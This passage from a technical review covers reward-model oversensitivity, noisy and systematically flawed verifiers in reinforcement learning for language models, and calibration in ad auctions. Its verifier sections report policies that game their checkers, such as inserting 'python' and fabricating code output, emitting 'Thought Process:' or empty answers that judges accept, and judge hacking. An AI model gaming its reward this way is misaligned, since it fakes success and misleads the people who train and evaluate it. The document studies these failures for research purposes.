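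Viswanathan and colleagues consider that test too lenient, because policy gradient methods can learn from differences of any size. They used the same prompts to measure discriminative ability and specificity, treating all correct answers as equally good and all wrong answers as equally bad. The tolerance was 10% of the spread of each prompt's scores. Each cell shows the result with raw scores first, then with clustered scores.

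| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Prompts with all correct answers above all wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% → 97.4% | 42.4% → 52.5% | 99.0% → 74.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% → 96.0% | 45.2% → 50.4% | 88.2% → 67.7% |
| GRM | 97.0% → 82.6% | 41.4% → 78.5% | 83.3% → 35.3% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% → 85.4% | 35.4% → 56.0% | 68.6% → 36.3% |

With raw scores, all four reward models almost always ranked a correct answer above a wrong one, but they treated fewer than half of the pairs of equally good answers as equal. Clustering raised the average of these two measures for every model, from 69.2% to 80.6% for GRM but only from 71.7% to 73.2% for Skywork V2. However, as the last column shows, clustering with GRM also increased the share of prompts where at least one correct answer scored level with or below a wrong one, from one in six to nearly two thirds.

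Averaging the dropout scores without clustering them did not help, so the improvement does not come from less noisy scores. Splitting each group at its median score raised specificity to about 60% but cut discriminative ability to about 67%. A median split always puts half the answers on each side, even if six out of eight are correct.

### Training with a preference for hedging

To see what oversensitivity does in training, the researchers gave reward models a known bias toward hedged answers. They collected answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prompts whose instructions a program can check, and sorted them by whether they followed the instructions and whether they sounded hedged ("possibly", "maybe") or confident ("very", "absolutely"). Most training pairs contrasted a correct answer with an incorrect one in the same style. The rest contrasted a hedged answer with a confident one, both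 correct or both incorrect, and marked the hedged one as better. These spurious pairs made up 10% of one dataset and 20% of another, and the researchers trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on each.

Policies trained on the raw scores first got better at following instructions, then got worse as training continued. With 20% spurious pairs, they also filled their answers with hedging words. One prompt was a riddle about a place that is easy to enter but hard to leave. After 32 steps, the policy trained on raw scores answered that it was most likely a casino, possibly a nightclub or a bar. By step 112, it used "possibly" in almost every clause. The policy trained on clustered rewards said that it was a casino, gave a reason, and wrote the identical answer at steps 64 and 112. On average, clustering allowed a modest increase in hedging but preserved the ability to follow instructions. Training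 on raw scores also hurt performance with 10% spurious pairs, but less severely.

A minority of the data could have this effect because the spurious labels never contradicted each other, and consistent labels produce large Bradley-Terry gaps. Hedging may also be easier to learn than following instructions. Once most answers in a group are correct, hedging can account for most of the remaining spread.

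A simpler remedy, clipping the most extreme 20% of scores, worked well when 10% of the pairs were spurious but failed badly when 20% were. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that when the bias is strong, clipping may remove more of the useful signal than of the bias.

Engineers who know that two answers are equally good can label them as a tie in the reward model's training data. *Bradley-Terry with ties* adds a tie to the usual two outcomes, with a parameter that sets how likely ties are. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on video generation, notes that ordinary Bradley-Terry models often assign sizeable reward gaps to pairs that people judged equal, and uses the version with ties to pull those gaps towards zero. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) selects the ties that do most to reduce a model's reliance on irrelevant features, so that a limited number of ties has more effect. In the hedging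 experiment, labelling the spurious pairs as ties would have taught the reward model to ignore hedging. Somebody must recognize the ties, however, whereas clustering can run on an existing reward model with no new labels.

### Twenty-four comparisons

The last experiment used the four public reward models as they were. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on 60,000 prompts, half of them mathematics and instruction-following tasks and half ordinary conversations. They used raw and clustered rewards at two strengths of KL penalty, and ran each combination three times. Testing on three benchmarks gave 24 comparisons. Clustering was better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of them, and the paper reports none of the other 14 as significantly worse.

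The results on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, show what this summary leaves out. The policy scored 47.2 before training.

| Reward model | β = 0.01, raw | β = 0.01, clustered | β = 0.05, raw | β = 0.05, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 | 49.6 | 51.9 | 52.6 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 | 47.8 | 51.6 | 33.4 |
| GRM | 39.5 | 45.9 | 48.5 | 49.0 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 | 38.0 | 20.8 | 45.1 |

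With Skywork V2 and the stronger penalty, clustering lowered the average score by 18 points. One of the three runs failed completely because the policy answered the worked examples in the prompt instead of the question. That failure made the standard deviation so large (28.3) that the drop did not count as significant. The same kind of failure occurred with raw rewards, so clustering may not have caused it. With the weaker penalty, Skywork V2's score fell by 2.3 points, which did not count as significant either because the one-standard-deviation ranges overlap.

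The 24 comparisons are not independent, because they come from only eight pairs of training set-ups, each tested on three benchmarks. If they were independent and clustering had no effect, ten clear gains and no clear losses would be very unlikely.

On MATH, clustering helped most with ArmoRM at both penalties and with GRM at the weaker one. In these three cases, training on raw scores had made the policy worse than when it started. Clustering undid much of this damage but left all three averages below 47.2. For GRM, raising β from 0.01 to 0.05 helped more than clustering, lifting the raw result from 39.5 to 48.5. An engineer with a poor reward model might therefore try a stronger KL penalty first, although with ArmoRM this did almost nothing and clustering helped a lot. All the results are for one policy and one training algorithm. Best-of-n, for example, might gain little from clustering,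 because it would have to choose at random within the top cluster.

### Useful and harmful variance

Razin and colleagues had argued that a good teacher needs high reward variance as well as accuracy. Viswanathan and colleagues reply that the source of the variance matters more than the amount. Variance between answers of different value helps the policy, and variance between equally good answers harms it. The two parts add up:

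total variance = variance between quality levels + average variance within a level.

About 40% of the variance in the seven Wimbledon scores is between correct and wrong names, and the other 60% is among names of equal value. The signal would look very informative if judged by its total variance.

The earlier result still holds after this reply, because its bound on training time applies whatever the source of the variance. The reply adds a way to measure the harmful part of that variance, at least on prompts for which someone has labelled equally good answers. The hedging experiment supports the reply's account, but the 24 comparisons support it only indirectly, since clustering also limits outliers and evens out the gaps between clusters.

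Even a small harmful part of a reward may change a policy. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used judges with different favourite animals to score outputs made of numbers or syllables, and policies picked up the favourites of the judges that trained them. The researchers split each reward into the average of two judges' scores and the part on which the judges differed. The second part accounted for only a few per cent of the reward's variance, but removing it stopped the transfer in both settings, while the policy still learned the task format and moved just as far from its starting point. The effect was fragile, and in one setting rewording the sentence that described the judge's preference removed it.

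Removing reward differences can also hinder training. GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same reward, and Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that clustering could slow learning and lower the best performance a model can reach. *ConRub-Med* (2026), which trains models to answer medical questions using a checklist-based score, reports eight identical rewards in 144 of 5,152 groups during the first pass through the data and in 398 by the third. About 80% of the tied groups were at or near the maximum score. The policy has nothing to learn from comparing these answers if they really are equally good. But when language models compared the tied answers, Qwen3-32B found a usable preference in 11% of the groups and the stronger GPT-5.1 in 31%. Some of the ties may therefore hide real differences, unless the stronger judge is just more sensitive to style.

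### Coarse and fine rating scales

Engineers can also avoid unwanted distinctions by using a coarser scale from the start. In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this with a model that checks other models' work. The model reads a question with one correct and one incorrect answer, rates both, and receives a reward that depends on how much higher it rates the correct one. They compared ratings from 0 to 10 with a scale of only four values: −2, −1, 1 and 2. They trained the model on programming questions and also tested it on mathematics. In the table, "average accuracy" is over 16 attempts per question, and "solved at least once" is the share of questions the model got right in at least one of those attempts.

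| Scale | Programming: average accuracy | Programming: solved at least once | Mathematics: average accuracy | Mathematics: solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 37% | 85% | 50% | 82% |
| Four values | 56% | 83% | 53% | 82% |

The coarse scale made the model far more reliable on programming questions but did not widen the range of questions it could solve. One explanation is that the fine scale is oversensitive. A model that rates the correct answer 6 and the other 5 makes the same right choice as one that rates them 9 and 2, and rewarding the larger gap more strongly teaches the model to use extreme ratings. Garg and colleagues instead suggest that small partial credits produce gradients too weak to learn from, which would make the fine scale too flat. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it changed both the ratings the model could write and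 the rewards it received.

Fine scales also cause a problem when most attempts fail. GRPO reinforces any attempt that scores above the group average, so it can reinforce a failed attempt because the others were worse. This cannot happen with rewards of 0 and 1, but in an early batch of training with graded rewards, 18% of all attempts were failures with a positive advantage. Garg and colleagues' main method, CoRPO, prevents this by keeping the baseline at or above the minimum reward for a correct answer. After training on programming, CoRPO scored 61.7% on mathematics compared with GRPO's 60.2%, but it did slightly worse on programming, with 65.5% against 67.1%.

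Other parts of a reward can also easily override small differences in quality. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) examined a method that adjusts rewards to discourage long answers. With continuous quality scores, the adjustment reversed the sign of an answer's advantage in 5% to 19% of cases, depending on the source of the scores. With the same scores reduced to two values, it did so in less than 1% of cases.

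But a coarse scale can discard useful information. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) trained policies with language models as judges and compared true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10. The ratings produced the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons, which could easily happen by chance. With the more capable judge, GPT-OSS-20B, they did so in 7 of 8. They also produced fewer tied rewards, so GRPO could learn from more groups. This suggests the right number of points on the scale depends on how many quality levels the judge can reliably tell apart.

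### Goblins in ChatGPT

An irrelevant preference can spread widely in a deployed product. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The habit grew stronger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced it to an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

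A reward meant to encourage playful, nerdy language caused the models' habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI compared the reward's scores for outputs to the same problem with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin", and outputs with these words scored higher on average in 76.2% of the datasets. The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy prompt, at nearly the same relative rate. OpenAI thinks that reusing the models' own outputs as training examples helped it spread. It found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5.

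Viswanathan and colleagues list goblin references among the harmful preferences that reward models pick up. The incident fits their account in that training amplified a consistent preference for something that did not make answers better, but it does not show that a *small* preference was enough. OpenAI does not give the difference in scores, but it writes of "particularly high rewards" for creature metaphors. If the gap was large, clustering might have kept it.

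Unlike a particular Wimbledon champion, a single "little goblin" might reasonably earn a higher score from a reward for playfulness. OpenAI notes that one could be harmless, even charming. The problem was the number of goblins across millions of conversations, which a reward model that scores one response at a time cannot measure. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress the goblins.

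## Right-or-wrong rewards from a checker that errs

For mathematics and programming, engineers can often replace the reward model with a checker, which compares an answer with a reference solution or runs code against tests, then returns 1 for right or 0 for wrong. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The two scores are as far apart as the scale allows, but the checker sometimes gives the wrong one. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of these mistakes. Programs that match answers against a reference mostly err by rejecting correct answers in unexpected formats, while test suites and language models acting as judges mostly err by accepting wrong ones. On the benchmark MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model acting as judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers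 and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

### The gap that random errors leave

The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Errors are random if their probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. A correct answer then earns TPR on average and a wrong one earns FPR, so the expected gap between them is

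J = TPR − FPR.

J is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for a coin flip. It is about 0.90 for the rule-based checker above and 0.50 for the language model.

Random errors therefore make the signal less sharp between correct and wrong answers, although every reward is still 0 or 1. Suppose half of a policy's answers are wrong, and the checker has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3. The reward variance is 0.24, almost the same as the 0.25 of a perfect checker. But only 0.09 of it comes from the difference between correct and wrong answers, and the other 0.15 is noise among answers of equal value. GRPO can't fix this by dividing by the standard deviation. That would restore the full signal if correct answers always earned 0.9 and wrong ones always earned 0.3, but here the standard deviation comes mostly from noise.

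### Three learning regimes

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what GRPO does with such a checker. Let w be the share of wrong answers that the policy gives to a prompt. The average reward is m = TPR − J·w, and its standard deviation is σ = √(m(1 − m)). Subtracting m and dividing by σ gives the expected advantages:

correct answer: J·w/σ,
wrong answer: −J·(1 − w)/σ.

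The difference between them is J/σ. In the simplest version of the model, a single logit z sets w. The policy gradient pushes z down at a rate of w(1 − w)·J/σ, and a small change in z changes w by w(1 − w) times as much. The share of wrong answers therefore changes at the rate

dw/dt = −η · (J/σ) · w²(1 − w)²,

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. Wrong answers die out if J is above zero, their share drifts at random if J is zero, and they take over if J is below zero.

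The table applies the formula to a policy that answers wrongly half the time. The learning rate is set so that, with a perfect checker, each update lowers the share of wrong answers by one percentage point.

| Checker | TPR | FPR | J | Advantage of a correct answer | Wrong share after one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | +1.00 | 49.0% |
| Noisy | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | +0.61 | 49.4% |
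| Coin flip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0 | 50.0% |
| Misleading | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.10 | 50.1% |

The noisy checker teaches about 60% as fast as the perfect one, but it leads to the same place. This is the "rate, not fate" of the paper's argument. Rad and colleagues estimate that training with a J of 0.5 takes about twice as many steps. (They print the ratio of the two speeds as proportional to 1/J, but by their own equation it is proportional to J, apart from the effect of σ.)

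The conclusion depends on the optimizer. Best-of-n with the noisy checker has to choose at random among the accepted answers, and 75% of those are correct (0.45/(0.45 + 0.15)). A larger n can't raise that figure. Training does better because it averages the checker's errors over many attempts, whereas best-of-n checks each answer once.

With a KL penalty, the noisy checker causes some permanent loss of accuracy as well as a delay. Rad and colleagues show that the share of wrong answers then settles above zero, at a level that depends on J. At the KL-penalized optimum, a reward gap of J multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(J/β). If β is 0.25 and the policy starts out half wrong, training leads to 98% correct answers with a perfect checker and 92% with the noisy one.

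### Deliberate errors in programming rewards

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems with GRPO and no KL penalty. They ran the real tests on each program, then flipped the verdict at random with fixed probabilities. The table gives the accuracy on 594 other problems after 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of these problems.

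| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction changed where the theory predicted. Training stopped after two passes through the data, so it is unknown whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up. The collapse at J = −0.1 was more drastic than such a small negative value suggests. Rad and colleagues note that failing policies may write longer answers, which get zero reward if they exceed the length limit, and that this would lower J further.

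With J at 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this with their formulas for late training, but those formulas favour the lenient checker, which has no false negatives. The main equation explains the result better. When 87% of answers are wrong, the strict checker, which has no false positives, accepts few answers, so its rewards have a small σ. Its J/σ is 1.55, compared with 0.68 for the lenient checker. In actual groups of eight, many of which would contain no accepted answer, the strict checker's speed advantage shrinks to about 25%.

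### A good result where there should be none

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) ran similar experiments on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems with three tests each. The reward was the share of tests passed, or −0.25 if the answer contained no code block. They trained mainly Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B, with smaller checks on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, and scored the trained models with the real tests on 90 held-out problems.

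They flipped test results in four ways: one result at a time, all results for one answer, one test's results for all 16 answers in a group, or all results in the group together. The last method turns every reward r into 1 − r, which reverses the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability p, the expected advantages are the correct ones multiplied by 1 − 2p, which equals J.

In a separate grid of 25 runs, Plesner and colleagues set the two error rates independently. For each group, one random draw decided whether all passes became failures, and another decided whether all failures became passes. The table shows the runs where the two rates were equal, alongside the experiments that flipped whole groups. All of them used Qwen3 8B, which scored 0.487 before training.

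| Rate of each error | J | Separate draws: peak score | Whole-group flips: peak score | Whole-group flips: average at steps 239 and 259 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | – | 0.900 | 0.890 |
| 5% | 0.9 | 0.892 | 0.888 | 0.882 |
| 15% | 0.7 | 0.899 | 0.892 | 0.885 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.869 | 0.880 | 0.870 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.851 | 0.817 | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0.0 | 0.781 | 0.599 | 0.355 |

Error rates of up to 30% lowered performance by about two points or less by the end of training, as one would expect if errors mainly slow learning. But the uncertainty is larger than these differences. At a 20% error rate, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

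The score at the bottom rose by almost 0.3 to 0.781, even though J is zero and the test results therefore contain no information on average. Part of the explanation is that Plesner and colleagues never corrupted the penalty for a missing code block. An answer with code received an average reward of 0.5 and an answer without it received −0.25, so the policy could still learn to finish its code. Early answers often ran out of space before doing so. If, for example, 30% of the untrained model's answers had no code and the rest averaged 0.80, the overall score would be about 0.49, and learning the format alone would raise it to 0.80. The paper's records don't show how much of the improvement came from this.

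The other part is that 0.781 is a peak, the highest of about 26 evaluations on the same 90 problems (averaged over two records with the same random seed). For whole-group flips at 50%, the peak averaged 0.599 over four seeds, but the late average was 0.355, below the untrained model. The grid has no published late average. Drawing its two errors separately may also have been less harmful, because at 50% exactly one of them occurs in half of all groups. All test results in such a group are then identical, so the model can learn only about format from it.

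Gupta and Joshi describe another experiment, in which purely random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but one possible explanation is that the Qwen model had seen the benchmark before. A higher score is therefore weak evidence that the policy learned anything from the checker.

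Even when errors are random, training results can differ at the same J. At an error rate of 10%, J was 0.8 whether the flips applied to whole groups, all results of single answers, or single test results, but Qwen3 8B's peak was 0.891, 0.864 and 0.854 respectively. Errors in single answers change the order within a group, while whole-group flips either preserve that order or reverse it completely. Results also depend on the policy. In work by Lv and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without errors, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%.

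### Wrong answers that always pass

In all these experiments, the checker passed wrong answers at random, and the policy could do nothing to make one more likely to pass. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026) compared such random errors with *systematic* ones, which depend on some feature of the answer. They used the GRPO variant DAPO to train two models for 500 steps on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and built a different fault into the checker for each run. The table gives the percentage of new sums solved at the first attempt.

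| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts results within 10% of the correct one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
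| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The policy got worse with the "python" checker, although the checker never rejected a correct answer and J therefore could not fall below zero. The earlier theory ruled this out because it gives all wrong answers the same expected reward. Suppose 20% of answers are correct, 10% are wrong but contain "python", and 70% are wrong and rejected. J is 0.875, higher than for most real judges. But GRPO gives both the correct answers and the "python" answers an advantage of +1.53, and the others −0.65. Which of the two accepted kinds spreads faster then depends on which is easier to learn. Including "python" is rewarded on every question, while a correct answer takes a new calculation each time.

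The policy also changes the checker's error rate as it learns. With the checker that accepted approximate results, the false positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every answer then received the same reward, and training stalled.

The two keywords had different effects because of the behaviour that came with them. Models trained with "Certainly" put the word before mostly sound reasoning, while those trained with "python" wrote code and made up its output. To test this explanation, Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo3-7B with about 60 three-word phrases as triggers, one per run. For each phrase they computed its *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that answers containing it would get from a perfect checker.

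| Phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | True reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases correlated with good answers spread and led to a plateau. Phrases correlated with bad answers caused a collapse if they were common at the start, and otherwise tended to disappear before the policy could exploit them. With "reason step by", the model ended up repeating the prompt.

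Randomness in the checker protected the policy even in this case. When "python" answers passed only half the time, the policy stopped exploiting them, and training went nearly as well as with a perfect checker. This fits how advantages are computed, since an answer that earns 0.5 on average falls below the group average once more than half of the answers pass. When "python" answers passed 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely.

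Systematic false negatives were far less dangerous than systematic false positives. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both then learned arithmetic. A policy can learn to avoid false negatives and still solve the task, unless the checker rejects every answer in a subject.

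### Errors in real checkers

Egashira and colleagues planted their errors, but Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors already present in the original MBPP tests, which accept some wrong programs every time because they overlook certain inputs. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 problems for 400 steps, using either the original tests or a much larger set as the reward, with five seeds for each. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. On new problems, scored with the larger set, the two groups of models differed by only 0.20 points, with an upper confidence limit of 0.75.

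These errors were systematic, and roughly half of them rewarded faulty code, but the share of false positives did not grow during training. The likely reason is that the gaps in the tests had nothing in common. The largest category of false positives was 55 different wrong programs, so no single mistake would earn reward on the next problem. False positives occurred in similar places with two other small models, but larger models, or models trained for longer, might still find a pattern.

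Language models used as judges have gaps that are much easier to exploit. Gupta and Joshi report that training against one judge, which tended to accept typical opening phrases, produced a policy that output only "Thought Process:" 94% of the time. In another experiment, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes a less extreme case in GRPO training on school mathematics, where judges accepted more and more answers while accuracy on held-out problems stayed flat or fell.

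The reassuring results therefore hold for errors that the policy can't learn to cause, though some accuracy is lost if training is short or has a KL penalty. They don't carry over to a checker with the same J whose false positives share a feature the policy can learn to produce. Measuring J before training isn't enough to tell which kind of checker is in use.

### Finding the errors during training

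Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that nobody can detect wrong answers the checker accepted from the prompts, answers, rewards and gradients alone. Training uses only the checker's verdicts, so the record would be the same if every accepted answer were correct. Suppose the share of answers accepted rises from 60% to 80%, while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 50% to 70%. The reward rises, but the share of all answers that are correct falls from 30% to 24%.

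Their language-model experiment is a starker example. The task was to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules, and the checker read only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were correct. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2-0.5B on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% copied hints and 40% answers the checker would reject. If the policy started with roughly that mixture, the initial FPR was 0.3/0.7, or 43%, and J was 0.57. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% of all answers were correct, and J had fallen to about 0.01.

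Moya and colleagues then added *audits*, which reveal whether an accepted answer is really correct. Their correction uses the errors that audits find to push the policy away from similar answers, in a direction chosen so that the acceptance rate can keep rising. The policy ended at 97.2% correct when they audited every accepted answer, and at 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. The task had only one kind of error, so auditing a quarter may not be enough on other tasks.

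Egashira and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, replacing the faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect checker on every tenth step was enough that training was only delayed instead of reaching a plateau, but they had to use it on every second step to prevent the "python" collapse. Even then, the policy usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

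## Ad auctions, where the highest prediction wins

In an ad auction, the size of the predictions matters as well as their order. *On Calibrated Predictions for Auction Selection Mechanisms* (McMahan and Muralidharan, 2012) describes how a search engine multiplies each advertiser's bid for a click by the predicted click rate and shows the ad with the highest product. Suppose ad A has a bid of $2 and a predicted rate of 3%, and ad B has a bid of $1 and a predicted rate of 5%. The products are 6 cents and 5 cents, so A wins. Squaring both predictions keeps B's above A's, but the products become 0.18 and 0.25 cents, so B wins. If both predictions are doubled instead, A still wins, but a platform that bases its own bids on the doubled predictions would overbid.

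### Better order, meaningless level

A standard click model gives each ad a raw score, the logit, which a sigmoid function converts into a probability p. Training minimizes the log loss, which is −ln p for a clicked ad and −ln(1 − p) for an unclicked one. The average loss is lowest when p equals the true click rate, so engineers can read the output as a probability.

Log loss scores each ad separately and gives a weak training signal when clicks are rare. Its slope with respect to an unclicked ad's logit is p, so training barely changes the logit of an unclicked ad predicted at 1%. A pairwise ranking loss uses the Bradley-Terry formula to compare a clicked ad with an unclicked one. If the two ads have equal scores, its slope with respect to the unclicked ad's score is 0.5. *Hierarchical Group-wise Ranking Framework for Recommendation Models* (2025) cites this stronger signal as a reason why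 adding a ranking loss helps when clicks are sparse.

The drawback of a ranking loss is that it determines only the differences between scores, so their level is arbitrary. Sheng, Yang and colleagues (2022) measured the effect at the Chinese company Alibaba in *Joint Optimization of Ranking and Calibration with Contextualized Hybrid Model*. They trained on 1.8 billion ad impressions and tested on 30 million from the next day. The ranking losses compared ads within a session, meaning those one user received within a short period such as ten minutes. In the table, "order" is the chance that a clicked ad scores higher than an unclicked one shown to the same user.

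| Training loss | Order | Predicted clicks ÷ actual clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 66.42% | 1.12 |
| ListNet, a ranking loss over whole lists | 67.14% | 27.16 |
| Log loss plus a pairwise ranking loss | 66.73% | 1.13 |
| JRC, Alibaba's joint method | 67.05% | 1.10 |

ListNet ranked the ads best, but its scores, read as probabilities, predicted 27 times as many clicks as there were. The paper's figures imply that users clicked on about 1.9% of the ads and that ListNet's average "probability" was about 51%, which is what a sigmoid gives for scores centred on zero.

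The simplest compromise is to add the two losses. Sheng and colleagues object that one logit then has to represent two things. Log loss is lowest when the gap between two ads' logits equals the difference in their log-odds, while ListNet's loss is lowest when the gap equals the difference in their log click rates. For click rates of 1% and 2%, these gaps are 0.70 and 0.69, so the conflict hardly matters, but for rates of 40% and 80%, they are 1.79 and 0.69.

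JRC, short for joint ranking and calibration, gives each ad two logits, t₁ for "click" and t₀ for "no click". The predicted click rate is the sigmoid of t₁ − t₀, and log loss keeps it calibrated. A second loss compares each ad with the others in its session, using t₁ if the ad was clicked and t₀ if it wasn't. Sessions without a click therefore contribute to this second loss, whereas ListNet's loss for them is zero.

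On Alibaba's data, JRC improved both order and calibration over log loss alone. On the public Avazu dataset, it improved order but raised expected calibration error from 0.0042 to 0.0065. JRC improved order by 0.63 points over log loss when it compared ads from the same session, but by only 0.12 points when it compared ads from the same training batch. In a five-day test on live traffic in May 2022, JRC raised the click rate by 4.4% and revenue per thousand impressions by 2.4%, and Alibaba adopted it.

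### Calibration as a separate step

Several companies that described their systems in 2025 and 2026 calibrate scores after training the ranking model. *MLPlatt* (Bajger, Dusek and colleagues, 2026) starts with a ranking model at Allegro, a Polish shopping site that mixes ads with ordinary search results, and trains a small network to turn its scores into click probabilities. The network receives an item's score and facts about the search, such as the phrase and the device, but nothing else about the item. A penalty discourages it from lowering the probability as the score rises. The network can therefore adjust the probabilities differently for each search, which a single correction for ListNet's factor of 27 could not do, and still preserve the order of items within each search.

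*Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (2026) describes a similar layer that also predicts the outcome for each of 25 positions on the page. *An Audio-centric Multi-task Learning Framework for Streaming Ads Targeting on Spotify* (2025) reports that dividing the logits by one fitted number per task worked about as well as more complex methods. At Meta, *MCGrad* (2025) corrects predictions for many overlapping groups of cases. On one of Meta's training platforms, it lowered the calibration error of 86% of models and improved the ranking of 80%, which a correction that only stretches or shifts all scores together could not do.

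Other teams still add a ranking loss to the click model. *PRECTR-V2* (2026), which describes a model used in search on the second-hand marketplace Xianyu, warns that such a loss inevitably affects the accuracy of predicted click probabilities. Even so, the model's predicted click totals were off by 1.7% on average, compared with 2.3% for the baseline. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) describes a new model that ranked items better but drew complaints because it overpredicted online. Correction factors estimated from training data reduced the calibration error by about 23%, and the ranking remained better than before.

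### Why the winner disappoints

Even a model with no systematic error overestimates the ads it selects. Fan and colleagues give an example with two ads that both have a true click rate of 0.5. The model predicts 0.4 or 0.6 for each ad, independently and with equal chance, so its average prediction for either ad is correct. The platform then picks the ad with the higher prediction. At least one ad gets 0.6 in three of the four possible cases, so the winner's average prediction is

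¾ × 0.6 + ¼ × 0.4 = 0.55.

With ten such ads, the average would be almost exactly 0.6, because the winner gets 0.4 only if all ten do.

In 2006, the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this bias the *optimizer's curse*. In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 3/(2√π), or about 0.85, so someone who picks it expects about 0.85 on average but gets zero. A textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives a figure of about 2 for 30 options. Best-of-n has the same bias because it also keeps the highest score.

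The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. The table uses their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), which fixed an error in their simulation. "Separation" is the distance between the true values of neighbouring options, in standard deviations of the error.

| Separation | Chance of picking the best option | Disappointment as first published | Corrected disappointment |
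|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.07 |

At a separation of 1, the choice is right almost three times out of four, but the winning estimate is still too high by about half a standard deviation, so the price can be wrong even when the choice is right.

### Unbiased and calibrated estimates

Fan's model is *unbiased*, which means that if engineers retrained it many times, its average prediction for each ad would equal that ad's true rate. It is not *calibrated*, because the ads it predicts at 0.6 have a true rate of 0.5. Unbiasedness averages over the possible predictions for a given true rate, while calibration averages over the possible true rates for a given prediction. Only calibration fits the buyer's situation, because a buyer knows the prediction but not the true rate. Smith and Winkler called this a matter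 of "proper conditioning".

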